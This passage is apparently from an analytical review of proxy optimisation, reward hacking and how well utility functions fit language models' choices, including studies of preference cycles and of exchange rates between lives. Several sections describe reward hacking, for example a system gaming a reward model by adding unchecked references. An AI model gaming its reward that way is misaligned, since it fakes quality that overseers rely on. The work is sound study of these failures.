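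In the extremal mechanism, optimisation leads to cases where the old relationship no longer holds. For the person who ranked holidays of up to fourteen days, a system that maximises the straight-line fit will book the longest holiday on offer, where she may be homesick. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this kind of error, where the model was always too simple, from a change in the world, such as her visa running out after ninety days.

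The causal mechanism operates when a system acts on a sign of quality instead of its cause. Suppose people comparing answers tend to prefer those with references, because careful writers both check their facts and cite their sources. A reward model fitted to these comparisons will give higher scores to answers with references. A system trained on it can then raise its score by adding references without checking any facts, which doesn't make its answers more accurate.

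In the adversarial mechanism, somebody else exploits the proxy. In the last section, three people ranked A over B over C, two ranked B over C over A, and least squares put B first. Suppose the two really prefer A to C, and put A last only to help B. If they had honestly ranked B over A over C, the least-squares values would have been 2 for A, 4/3 for B and −10/3 for C, so A would have won. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a fitting method, the Median-of-MLEs, that leaves labellers with little to gain from misreporting their preferences. It also studies random dictatorship, which follows the ranking of one person drawn at random. Nobody can gain by lying under that rule, but the result depends heavily on who is drawn.

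### Can any proxy be safe?

Some results hold regardless of the particular error in the fitted utility. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a world with several valuable features, limited resources and a proxy that counts only some of the features. Each feature has a minimum value. They prove that if optimisation of the proxy converges, every feature missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. This happens because lowering a missing feature that is still above its minimum frees resources that can raise a feature the proxy counts.

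Neth illustrates this in *Against Proxy Optimization* with happiness x and beauty y, where the true utility is x + y, neither can be negative, and resources limit the two to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best feasible state has both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Optimising a proxy that counts only happiness gives x = 4.25 and y = 0. If both features started at 3, this reduces the total from 6 to 4.25. But if both started at 2, the total rises from 4 to 4.25, so the world can end up better off than before despite losing all its beauty.

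Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called compactness to show when optimisation does harm. Roughly, it requires that, ignoring the floors, the feasible states above any given level of utility form a bounded set. They prove that, under this condition, optimisation pushes true utility below any given level if the floor of some missing feature is low enough.

Neth's first objection is that the floors may not be that low, as the second starting point shows. The second is that compactness excludes every utility function with a lower limit, although proxies can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. For example, we can replace x + y with an S-shaped function of x + y that always lies between 0 and 1. The order of the states, the best state and the state that the proxy leads to all stay the same, but compactness no longer holds. All the outcomes here are certain,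 so only their order should matter. Compactness depends on more than the order, which suggests that it doesn't explain the failure.

Neth instead proposes a condition called actual balance, which holds when some feature missing from the proxy is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Under this condition, optimising the proxy eventually leaves the world worse off than it started. The condition holds when happiness and beauty both start at 3, and fails when both start at 2. It requires only a ranking of states, which is more information than the proxy contains but less than a full utility scale. It also comes close to assuming the conclusion, so the argument is only as strong as the case for believing that some unmeasured feature matters this much. Like the earlier theorems, it does not show how soon the harm arrives.

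*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) defines a stronger guarantee. It calls a proxy unhackable if increasing the proxy's expected value can never decrease the expected true reward. It proves that when an agent can choose any policy, including ones that act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if either it or the true reward is constant, or, trivially, if both rank all policies identically.

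Random policies let the agent choose lotteries that mix outcomes in any proportion, and expected reward is linear in those proportions. Unless the two rewards rank all lotteries the same way, some change of proportions raises one and lowers the other. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, two rewards that rank all lotteries the same way can differ only in their zero and unit. So a useful proxy for choices between lotteries is completely safe only if it gets all the spacing between outcomes right. If the agent can choose only from a finite set of policies, or only policies that never randomise, useful unhackable proxies do exist.

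A proxy may not need to be completely safe. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a less strict definition of hackability, from Laidlaw and colleagues. Under this definition, the proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and it is hackable only if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. By a similar standard, the happiness proxy fails if the world starts at 3 and 3, but passes if it starts at 2 and 2.

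### How far can a reward model be pushed?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this decline in language models in 2022. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices, and optimised language models against the proxies. They measured the distance between the optimised model and the original by the Kullback–Leibler divergence K, which grows as the probabilities of the model's answers change. Choosing the best of N answers, for instance, gives a K slightly less than log N. The gold reward first rose with the square root of K, and then levelled off or fell.

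They found no clear rule for how much the amount of comparison data mattered. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They model answers as having independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ, and prove that the average gain from M comparisons is at most

σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit holds for any way of using the comparisons, and some designs come within a constant factor of it.

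The gain therefore depends on whichever is smaller, the divergence or the logarithm of the amount of data. Once K passes roughly log(pM), further optimisation has no information to use and mostly selects for errors. Adding data raises the limit on the gain very slowly. If p is 1, going from 300,000 comparisons to 600,000 raises it by less than 3%, and doubling the limit for 1,000 comparisons would take several trillion comparisons.

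Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, using up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97–99% of the variation in the gold reward. This supports their view that optimising a reward is like choosing the best of many random draws on noisy evidence, as with the 100 outcomes above. But the gold model is a stand-in for people, so the experiment can't measure errors in how people judge answers.

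Larger reward models help too. In its review of earlier work, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that larger proxy reward models led to higher gold scores, and that among models trained directly on comparisons, one with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion. However, more capable agents often exploited badly specified rewards more, reaching a higher proxy reward and a lower true one.

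DPO doesn't use a separate reward model, but according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, the reward implicit in a DPO-trained model also departs from what people want as the model moves further from the original. Retraining a separate reward model on new human comparisons slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before.

### Averaging over what people might want

Armstrong argues in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* that much of the trouble comes from leaving out what we already know. He imagines an agent that can invest a budget of 1,000 in 1,005 variables, where investing x in a variable sets it to √x. People care about five known variables and 100 of the other 1,000, but the agent doesn't know which 100.

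An agent that maximises only the five known variables invests 200 in each, which sets each to about 14 and all the others to zero. The 105 variables that people care about add up to about 71. If the agent instead maximises the expected total, weighting each unknown variable by its one-in-ten chance of mattering, it sets each known variable to about 8 and each of the others to about 0.8, and the total for the variables that matter rises to about 122.

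Armstrong also considers an agent that believes human value is fragile, and so maximises the expected value of the worst-off variable that people care about. This agent raises every variable that people might care about to about the same level. If 40 of the unknown variables take a lot of resources to raise, the agent will still raise them, because it is almost certain that people care about at least one of them.

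The argument works well if we can list the candidates and know roughly how likely each one is. Armstrong concedes that listing them is a challenge, and that a variable could matter without the agent knowing whether people want it high or low. Commenters add that the method doesn't handle actions with perverse side effects on the known variables, or other agents that exploit the proxy, and Armstrong agrees about the other agents. Another worry is that relationships may change under optimisation. Armstrong replies that an agent that expects this will be more cautious, but it still has to expect the right kind of change.

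If we know an agent only through a ranking, averaging over candidate utility functions also requires a common unit, since multiplying one candidate's numbers by ten would give it ten times the weight. We then need a probability for each candidate. If we set C at 0 and A at 1, and consider every position for B between them equally likely, B's average utility is 0.5. The agent's choices only place B between C and A, so the 0.5 comes from our prior beliefs.

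In *The reverse Goodhart problem*, Armstrong points out that optimising a proxy need not end badly. For example, if we maximise the welfare of the worst-off person as a proxy for average welfare, the average may eventually rise faster than the proxy. Expecting a proxy to fail therefore requires a reason specific to the goal. One commenter suggests a general reason: strong optimisation leads far from familiar conditions, and a correlation observed under those conditions is no reason by itself to expect one elsewhere.

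### Stopping early

If a proxy works near the starting point but fails far from it, the obvious precaution is to limit how far optimisation moves from that point. Aouad and colleagues' result suggests making the permitted divergence proportional to the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund and colleagues, 2026) also supports caution. According to Aouad and colleagues' summary, an agent that optimises over a large enough space of outcomes ends in catastrophe with high probability.

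A fixed limit prevents real improvements when the proxy happens to be good. Neth considers a more flexible rule: optimise until things start getting worse, then stop and build a better proxy. This rule needs no cardinal scale, only a judgement of whether each step made things better or worse. But some harm appears only after a delay, and things can get worse for reasons unrelated to the optimisation. If the optimiser is an AI system, the rule also works only if the system lets people switch it off.

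## Do language models choose as if they had one utility function?

Researchers have also begun to fit utilities to the choices of language models, as well as to those of people. Language models are convenient subjects because they can answer thousands of questions of the form "A or B?" *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) fitted utilities to the choices of 23 models and concluded that the larger ones have coherent value systems. Three studies from 2026 asked newer models harder questions and found a good deal of inconsistency.

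### From 500 outcomes to a utility function

Mazeika and colleagues used 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, a 10% fall in global poverty, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. In each prompt, they gave the model two of these as options A and B and asked it to answer with the letter of the one it would prefer. They presented every pair in both orders, because some models favour a particular letter when a choice is close. In most experiments the model answered each prompt ten times. They averaged each outcome's share of the answers over the two orders and used the result as the probability that the model prefers that outcome to the other.

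Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so the researchers asked about only some of them. They began with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appeared equally often, and fitted utilities to the answers. They then repeatedly added pairs whose outcomes had similar fitted utilities and few comparisons so far, refitting after each batch. This design is sensible because a random start usually links all the outcomes together, and close pairs tend to produce the reversals that a finite fit needs. An optional last step is more doubtful, because it adds the fit's confident predictions to the data as though the model had given those answers, and then fits again.

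The utilities come from a Thurstone model that gives each outcome its own amount of noise:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))).

Here μ is an outcome's average utility and σ² is its variance, so the fit has 1,000 parameters for 500 outcomes. An outcome that the model judges erratically can have a large variance without making the others look erratic. Under this fit, the outcome with the higher μ in any pair is chosen more than half the time, whatever the variances are.

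Mazeika and colleagues then tested the fitted utilities on choices left out of the fitting, by counting how often the outcome with the higher utility was the one the model usually picked. This accuracy rose with the models' capability, measured by scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Cycles also became rarer, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of randomly drawn groups of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with 25% for an agent that tosses a coin for each choice.

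They also gave a model each outcome on its own and trained a linear formula to predict the outcome's utility from the model's internal activations. In larger models, this formula predicted choices almost as well as the freely fitted utilities. The formula scores each outcome separately, so much of what determines the choices seems to depend on the individual outcomes rather than on how they are paired. That doesn't show that the model uses such a score when it chooses. Activations encode many properties of a text, probably including how pleasant it sounds, and a formula trained on choices will use anything that correlates with those choices.

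### How much order do few cycles imply?

An agent can have very few cycles and still make only coarse distinctions. Suppose it sorts the 500 outcomes into five levels of 100, from terrible to wonderful. It always picks the outcome on the higher level, and chooses at random between two on the same level. Three outcomes can form a cycle only if they all share a level. About 3.9% of groups of three do, and a quarter of those form a cycle, so the overall rate is just under 1%. A utility function with five values would correctly predict about 90% of this agent's choices between new pairs.

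This agent isn't irrational, since it could be indifferent between outcomes on the same level. But we can't tell from a cycle rate below 1% whether a language model makes finer distinctions than this agent does.

Completeness is harder to test, because a forced choice always produces an answer. Mazeika and colleagues instead measure decisiveness, which is how confidently a model favours one outcome across variations of the same question. They found that larger models are more decisive, and interpret this as a form of emerging completeness. But an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes has complete preferences and isn't decisive at all, while an agent with many preference gaps could be fully decisive if it picked the alphabetically first outcome whenever it couldn't compare two.

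### Do the utilities carry over to lotteries?

Accuracy on held-out choices tests only the order of the utilities. Mazeika and colleagues' test of expected utility also bears on their spacing. They had models compare lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, with other options. They then fitted a utility to each lottery and compared it with the probability-weighted average of the prizes' utilities. The fitting does not force these two numbers to agree, so the comparison can check a scale built from sure outcomes. They also used lotteries without stated probabilities, such as a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election, whose utility should be the average of the utilities of each possible Democratic winner, weighted by their chances. In both versions, the average error, or gap between the two numbers, was smaller in more capable models. For the lotteries without stated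 probabilities, the correlation between MMLU accuracy and error was about −0.68.

The trend alone is weak evidence for a cardinal scale, because a model can greatly reduce its error just by learning that a lottery is better than its worst prize and worse than its best. Suppose utilities are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and each lottery offers an even chance of two unrelated prizes. If a model gives each lottery the utility of a random outcome from the list, its average error is about 0.98. If it places each lottery at a random point between its two prizes, the error falls to about 0.28, although the model still has no consistent attitude to risk. The error has to be well below 0.28 to support a cardinal scale, and it can fall as models scale up without getting that low.

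A related test used 20 two-step processes, each with two starting states and two final states. One starting state might lead to the good ending 70% of the time, and the other only 20%. If a model values the starting states purely as means to an end, the utility of each should equal the average of the endings' utilities, weighted by how likely each ending is from that state. Larger models came closer to this pattern. The fit was much worse when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely. This suggests that the models value some states for what normally follows from them.

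### Strengthening an outcome in seven steps

A utility function that fits 500 outcomes may still fail on a new one. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) examines how models' preferences change when an outcome gets slightly better or worse. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved A to B.

The researchers took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, making a ladder of seven. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then checked 146 ladders, and 100 passed. The researchers had models choose between every version and each of 30 fixed outcomes, 20 times per pair, with each option listed first half the time. Each ladder therefore has 30 curves, one per fixed outcome, showing how often a model picks each version over that outcome. If a model is coherent, its curves should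 never fall as the versions get stronger.

Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5% of curves never fell, and the share ranged from 10.1% to 80.1%. The overall trend was much more orderly. When the researchers fitted each curve with the closest one that never changes direction, the average R² was 0.932, where 1 is a perfect fit, although a steadily falling curve would also score high. When models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time. So a model might almost always pick the fifth version over the fourth, yet pick the fifth less often than the fourth when each is compared with some other outcome.

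Ajayi and colleagues take this as evidence that the models' values are incoherent. But the free coffee had a similar effect on the choice between Cardiff and Bangkok, and a preference gap would produce the same pattern. Win rates can also fall without a cycle. If a model's win rate drops from 95% to 85%, the curve fails the test even though the model still picks the same outcome most of the time.

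Some reversals may also come from flaws in the ladders, because a change in wording can have a side effect that makes the supposedly better version less attractive. GPT-5.5 judged ten times whether each step changed only the intended property, and only nine of the 146 ladders had a clean result on all six steps. Ajayi and colleagues discarded 22 clear failures and kept the 115 inconclusive ladders unless they failed another check.

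### How many reversals could be noise?

Ajayi and colleagues illustrate a coherent model with win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90%. If these were a model's true rates and its 20 answers to each question were independent, the observed curve would still fall at some point more than half the time by chance. Two neighbouring versions with true rates of 50% and 55% would come out in the wrong order in about 32% of samples.

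However, the answers weren't independent. The researchers set the temperature to 0, which should make a model give its most likely answer each time, so asking again mostly yields the same answer. They report that win rates were usually near 0 or 1, which leaves less room for this kind of noise than the calculation suggests. They describe a resampling check that would estimate how many reversals are due to chance, but report no results from it.

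Repeating a prompt also can't show how much the choices depend on its wording. Each version has only one wording, and another wording of the same idea might have won more often. Testing several paraphrases of each version would show whether the reversals come from the meaning or the phrasing.

The strict test can also be too lenient, because a completely flat curve passes it. Suppose that, for the agent with five levels, none of the improvements moves an outcome to a higher level. Each outcome would then always win or always lose against any given outcome on another level, so those curves would be flat. If the 30 fixed outcomes were spread evenly over the levels, about 80% of the agent's curves would pass, even though the agent ignored every improvement.

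The highest score in the study was 80.1%, for Opus 4.6 with reasoning, meaning that the model writes out its thinking before answering. Opus clearly responded to many of the improvements, since 58% of its curves had a statistically significant upward trend. But at least 22% of its curves passed the strict test without such a trend.

This also complicates the finding that reasoning makes models more coherent. Ajayi and colleagues tested six models both ways:

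| Reasoning off → on | Curves that never fall | Curves with a significant rise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% → 58.2% | 86.1% → 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% → 74.3% | 82.3% → 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% → 58.6% | 77.2% → 66.3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% → 80.1% | 63.5% → 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% → 74.0% | 89.6% → 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% → 70.7% | 79.1% → 75.8% |

Reasoning raised the share of curves that never fall in five of the six models, with large increases in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family. But it lowered the share of curves with a significant rise in all six. Part of the improvement may therefore come from models firmly choosing the same side whichever version they see. That could count as more coherent, but it doesn't make the models more sensitive to what makes an outcome better.

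Size mattered less than reasoning in this study. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest of its family, did better with reasoning than the full-sized GPT-5.4 did without it, and Mini beat the full-sized model both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 60.0%, slightly above GPT-5.4 with reasoning. This seems to contradict Mazeika and colleagues, but they included models with as few as half a billion parameters, and coherence might rise quickly with size at first and then level off. The newer study tested only one family in several sizes, so it provides little evidence about scale in general.

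The results also varied by subject. With reasoning on, 89% of curves about life and species never fell, compared with 39% of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training data, and argue that ordinary imprecision would affect all subjects equally. The idea is plausible, but the comparison uses only four ladders about life and species and three about personal freedom.

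### One ordering or several?

Contradictory choices might also come from several consistent orders, as they did with Condorcet's voters. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this on seven open-weight models. The models compared items from four lists of 50: jokes by funniness, US cities by population, isotopes by half-life, and pedestrians by which one a self-driving car should sacrifice. Each model compared every pair within a list under four wordings of the instructions, with the two items presented in both orders.

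Their test uses strong stochastic transitivity, the rule that the free coffee broke. For each group of three, ranked A, B, C by overall win rate, they calculated the shortfall

max(P(A over B), P(B over C)) − P(A over C),

counting it as zero when it was negative, and averaged the results. Sampling noise alone produces some shortfall. To estimate how much, they simulated 1,000 data sets from a single ordering, in which the chance of picking one item over another depended only on the gap between their overall win rates.

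The real shortfall was larger than the simulated one for nearly every model and list, and it stayed larger when Chawla and colleagues looked at one wording and one order at a time. The typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points, for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities, to about 9 points, for OLMo 3 7B on pedestrians. They conclude that sampling noise around a single ordering can't explain the contradictions.

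However, their simulation assumes that the noise has the same distribution for every item. Mazeika and colleagues' model doesn't assume this, and it can break strong stochastic transitivity without producing any cycles. Suppose three outcomes have these utilities:

| | Average utility | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 |
| C | 0 | 0.4 |

The agent picks A over B 69% of the time, B over C 98% of the time, and A over C 84% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 98% for A over C, so the agent falls 14 points short. Its majority choices still fit the order A, B, C.

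The result therefore counts against the Bradley-Terry model and the simplest Thurstone model, but not against the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted. (Even for equal noise, Chawla and colleagues justify using gaps in win rates only when the items' underlying values lie close together.)

A cycle in a language model's usual choices would be a problem for both kinds of model if it were too large to be a sampling accident. Chawla and colleagues give one example, from OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B. It usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. The average shortfall doesn't show how common such cycles are.

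As an alternative to a single ordering, they fit a mixture. They assume that for each question the model draws one of up to five orderings. It then tosses a coin with some probability α, and otherwise chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula. If π is the probability of drawing an ordering, u is an item's value in that ordering and F is the logistic curve, then

P(x over y) = Σ π × [α/2 + (1 − α) × F(u(x) − u(y))],

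where the sum runs over the orderings, each with its own π, α and u.

The number of orderings needed to fit the answers varied widely. Google's Gemma 4 31B needed one for pedestrians, cities and isotopes, but about three for jokes. DeepSeek-R1 14B needed almost five for pedestrians, although the method became less reliable at five in simulations with known answers. The researchers also applied the method to people's answers about the pedestrians. The main ordering, with 59% of the weight, favored children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, favored doctors and executives.

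A model with several orderings doesn't necessarily have several sets of values. Cities have a correct order by size, and Denver is the 19th largest in the United States. In DeepSeek-R1 14B, two orderings with a combined weight of 41% rank Denver third among the 50 cities on the list, while the dominant ordering ranks it 41st. This is hard to see as a disagreement about values, and Chawla and colleagues call it structured confusion.

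A Thurstone model could describe much of this confusion with a single order and a large variance for Denver. Unlike such a model, mixtures can produce cycles in what the agent usually chooses and can represent outcomes whose values rise and fall together, for instance if a language model that protects children in a given answer would also have protected pregnant women.

Chawla and colleagues tested their mixture by hiding a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicting the choice in each hidden pair. In most cases the mixture did at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry ordering, and it gained most on isotopes and pedestrians. But they did not compare it with a Thurstone model with unequal variances, so we don't know how much of the gain requires more than one ordering.

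### Asking for amounts

Researchers could also ask a model for amounts of money instead of choices. This would give the spacing directly if the amounts were consistent with each other. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether they are in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave six models a person's description of what she wants and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Some questions asked for the most she would pay for an item. Others gave two priced offers and asked how much the second price would have to change to make her indifferent between them.

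Ford and colleagues let each item have any value and assume only that an offer is worth the item's value minus its price. Suppose flight X is on sale for $300 and flight Y for $380, and the model answers that a traveler would pay at most $400 for X and $550 for Y. The offers are then worth $100 and $170 to her, so Y's price could rise by $70 before she became indifferent between the two. If the model answers $30 when asked directly for that increase, its answers are inconsistent by $40. The closest single utility function, by least squares, assigns about $413 to X and about $537 to Y, and differs from each of the three answers by about $13.

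They also compared direct answers with chains of answers that go through a third offer. The price change that makes her indifferent between A and B should equal the change from A to the third offer plus the change from that offer to B. They averaged repeated answers for all these comparisons, which reduces random variation but doesn't remove lasting disagreements. They found large and persistent disagreements, particularly between the two types of question.

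In the flight example, every answer makes Y the better offer. The answers differ only in how much better Y is, so a test of the order alone would not detect the disagreement.

These results concern a model's judgements about a person it has read about, and its own choices may be more or less consistent than those judgements. The assumption about prices could also fail for a perfectly consistent person. If a higher rent left her short of money for everything else, an extra $100 would hurt her more in an expensive apartment than in a cheap one. This seems less likely to matter for a hotel room.

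### One agent that fits all the findings

The agent with five levels needs only two more habits to reproduce the main pattern in these studies. First, it picks the better of two versions of the same outcome when it sees them side by side. Second, it gives a typical market price when asked what something is worth, but weighs the features of two offers when asked to compare them.

On a varied list of 500 outcomes, this agent would have a cycle rate of about 1%, and a fitted utility function would predict about 90% of its choices. The agent would recognise nearly every improvement in a direct comparison, but an improved outcome's win rates against other outcomes on the same level would vary by chance. It would also violate strong stochastic transitivity, as in the free coffee example. Such violations could occur among Chawla and colleagues' pedestrians, since the list includes the same types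 of people with different crossing signals. The agent's stated prices would also contradict its comparisons of offers.

A utility function fitted to this agent could safely predict that it would prefer a fall in global poverty to a kayak, but not whether it would prefer a slightly better kayak to a bicycle. Because the agent never reverses a choice between levels, the fitting software would determine the distances between the five levels. It would also determine any exchange rate between outcomes on different levels, such as the rates between human lives that Mazeika and colleagues calculate for language models.

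## How far do the inferred values depend on the way the question is put?

The most quoted result from Mazeika and colleagues is an exchange rate between human lives. They report that OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They also report that it would trade about ten Christian lives for one atheist life, and that it values its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They add that the model may deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked outright.

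Nobody asked GPT-4o for these rates. They come from a calculation, and each of its steps adds an assumption.

### From forced choices to ten lives for one

1. The model chooses between outcomes such as saving some number of lives in one country and some number in another. The calculation assumes that every forced choice expresses a preference or a tie.
2. The Thurstone fit gives each outcome a utility. This assumes that normally distributed noise explains the model's inconsistency.
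3. For each country, the researchers fit a curve to the utilities of saving N lives, U(N) = a ln N + b. This assumes that each doubling of N adds the same amount of utility.
4. They find the number of American lives whose utility on the curve equals that of one Japanese life. This assumes that the model would be indifferent at that number if someone asked.
5. They repeat the calculation in the other direction and combine the results into one rate. This assumes that the same rate holds however many lives are at stake.

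An exchange rate doesn't necessarily require cardinal utility. If a model picks one Japanese life over eight American lives, but twelve American lives over one Japanese life, its rate lies between eight and twelve on any scale that preserves the order. The assumptions matter more when the crossing point comes from the curve rather than from the model's choices.

Suppose a model picks one Japanese life over one American life 79% of the time. With a noise variance of 1 for each outcome, that is a utility gap of 1.15. The exchange rate then depends on the slope a, which measures how much the number of lives affects the model's choices:

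| Slope a | Picks ten American lives over one | American lives per Japanese life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 79% | 10 |
| 0.25 | 66% | 100 |

The model favours Japan equally strongly in every row. The rate rises because the number of people saved has less effect on the model's choice. A rate of ten means only that changing the country affects the choice as much as multiplying the number of lives by ten, so it could come from strong national favouritism or a weak response to numbers.

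Mazeika and colleagues found that the curves usually fit very well, and they left out any country, person or group whose mean squared error exceeded 0.05. But a model that ignored the number of lives would produce a flat line and pass this check, and then no number of American lives would be worth one Japanese life. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which also fits utilities to choices about saving lives, uses a rank correlation to check whether utility rises with the number saved. This can detect the wrong order but not a slope that is too shallow.

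The slopes can also differ between countries, in which case no single exchange rate describes the model's trade-offs. If the slope is 0.5 for American lives and 0.6 for Japanese lives, and ten American lives equal one Japanese life, then a hundred Japanese lives equal about 2,500 American lives, or 25 American lives per Japanese life. If the comparison starts from one American life, the rate is 6.8.

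### What would the claim ordinarily mean?

GPT-4o's forced choices between lives are only weak evidence of how it would act in other settings, because advising a general or running a factory involves instructions, responsibilities and other considerations that a two-line question leaves out. Someone who hears that GPT-4o would give up ten Americans to save one Japanese person will probably expect it to act that way, for example by recommending such a sacrifice when advising on a war, counting a Japanese life ten times as heavily when comparing charities, or accepting ten times the risk of death for its American workers if it ran a company. Researchers could test each of these predictions in a simulation.

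The wording of the question also allows a more innocent reading. The prompt describes the options as "observations about the state of the world" and asks which implied state the model would prefer, so a model could treat them as two pieces of news. News that doctors have saved a thousand people from a deadly disease implies that a thousand people had it, which is more alarming in Iceland than in India. Someone who values everyone equally could reasonably prefer the news from India. To rule out this reading, the question would have to specify that the people in the other option die.

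Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the wording mattered. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the request, changed the option labels and put the questions after long software-engineering logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini remained highly correlated across these changes, so they don't depend on one particular wording.

A high correlation across a varied list can hide a large change in one part of it. Suppose differences between countries contribute a standard deviation of 0.2 to the utilities, and everything else contributes 1. If a new wording removed the national differences, the old and new utilities would still have a correlation of 0.98. Other kinds of context may matter more than software logs do. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that the context in which a model is deployed shifts its ranking of countries.

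### Letting the model say "no preference"

All of these variations kept the forced choice. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) removed it in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They asked GPT-4o to compare saving one person from one country with saving one person from another, for every pair of the 11 countries in the exchange-rate analysis. They ran each pair three times in each order, at the original temperature of 1.

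On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose the middle every time, so every country scored exactly 0.50. On a four-point scale without a middle, the scores formed a hierarchy of countries. Khan and colleagues conclude that such answers result largely from how researchers ask for them. They averaged ratings and did not calculate exchange rates, so their experiment tests whether there is a hierarchy but not whether the rate is ten.

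Random tie-breaking doesn't explain the hierarchy on the four-point scale. If GPT-4o had no leaning and broke ties at random, its forced answers should also have ranked the countries nearly equal. It may break ties using some faint association with a country, much as a person might pick the nearer of two identical shops, or it may have a real preference that it was trained not to state.

Choices between unequal numbers of people would help separate these explanations. A tie-breaker should stop mattering once one option saves more people, while a model that values one Japanese life as much as ten American lives should still save one Japanese person over five Americans. Mazeika and colleagues did vary the numbers to derive their exchange rates, which counts against a pure tie-breaker. But they offered no neutral answer, and Khan and colleagues compared only one life with one life, so neither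 experiment combined unequal numbers with a neutral answer.

Offering a neutral option doesn't always remove a bias. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) added "Prefer not to answer" to comparisons from tests of social bias, and models' preferences rarely moved by more than five percentage points. When models did choose, they chose much as they had under forced choice. A model's abstention rate was also a poor guide to its bias. So we can't take GPT-4o's neutral answers as proof of equal regard.

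### Abstract values and concrete dilemmas

Neutral answers also affect whether a model's stated values appear to match its choices in particular cases. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, studied this in 24 models and 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and justice. For stated preferences, they asked which of two values should take priority. For revealed preferences, they used 3,000 written dilemmas with two possible actions. Reporting a lie might support truthfulness, for example, while letting it continue to save a life might support care. Each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for the values behind the other. (These are still answers to a questionnaire, although a more concrete one.)

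They then compared each model's two rankings by Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for unrelated ones:

| Where the model could answer "equal" or "it depends" | Agreement between the rankings |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | Varied widely, about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Abstract questions only | Markedly higher across models, about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Abstract questions and dilemmas | Near zero or negative for many models |

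When abstract questions included a neutral option, models chose it between 48% and 100% of the time. This seems sensible, since whether privacy outranks protection depends on whose privacy is at stake and what the danger is. A forced answer to such a question is probably mostly noise, so removing it can improve the ranking.

The choice of protocol also affected whether agreement appeared to rise with capability. Among the 16 models scored on a general capability index, more capable models showed closer agreement (correlation 0.58) when only the abstract questions allowed neutrality, but there was no clear relationship when every answer was forced.

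Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of both rankings, which can greatly reduce the data. They asked about each of the 240 ordered pairs of values in five wordings, for a total of 1,200 questions. If a model answers neutrally 99% of the time, only 12 answers remain for ranking 16 values. The researchers excluded models above that rate, but a model just below it would have almost as little data.

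Discarding neutral answers can also misrank a value. Suppose one value wins two comparisons and ties 98, while another wins 80 and loses 20. If the ties are dropped, the first value has a win rate of 100% and ranks above the second, at 80%. If each tie counts as half a win, the first value's rate falls to 51% and it ranks below the second.

The way neutral answers are counted changes the fitted utility. Suppose a model picks X 30 times, Y 10 times and neither 60 times. Discarding the neutral answers gives X a 75% win rate and a logistic utility gap of 1.10. Counting each neutral answer as half a vote for each option gives X a 60% win rate and a gap of 0.41. Neither result shows that the model usually declined to choose.

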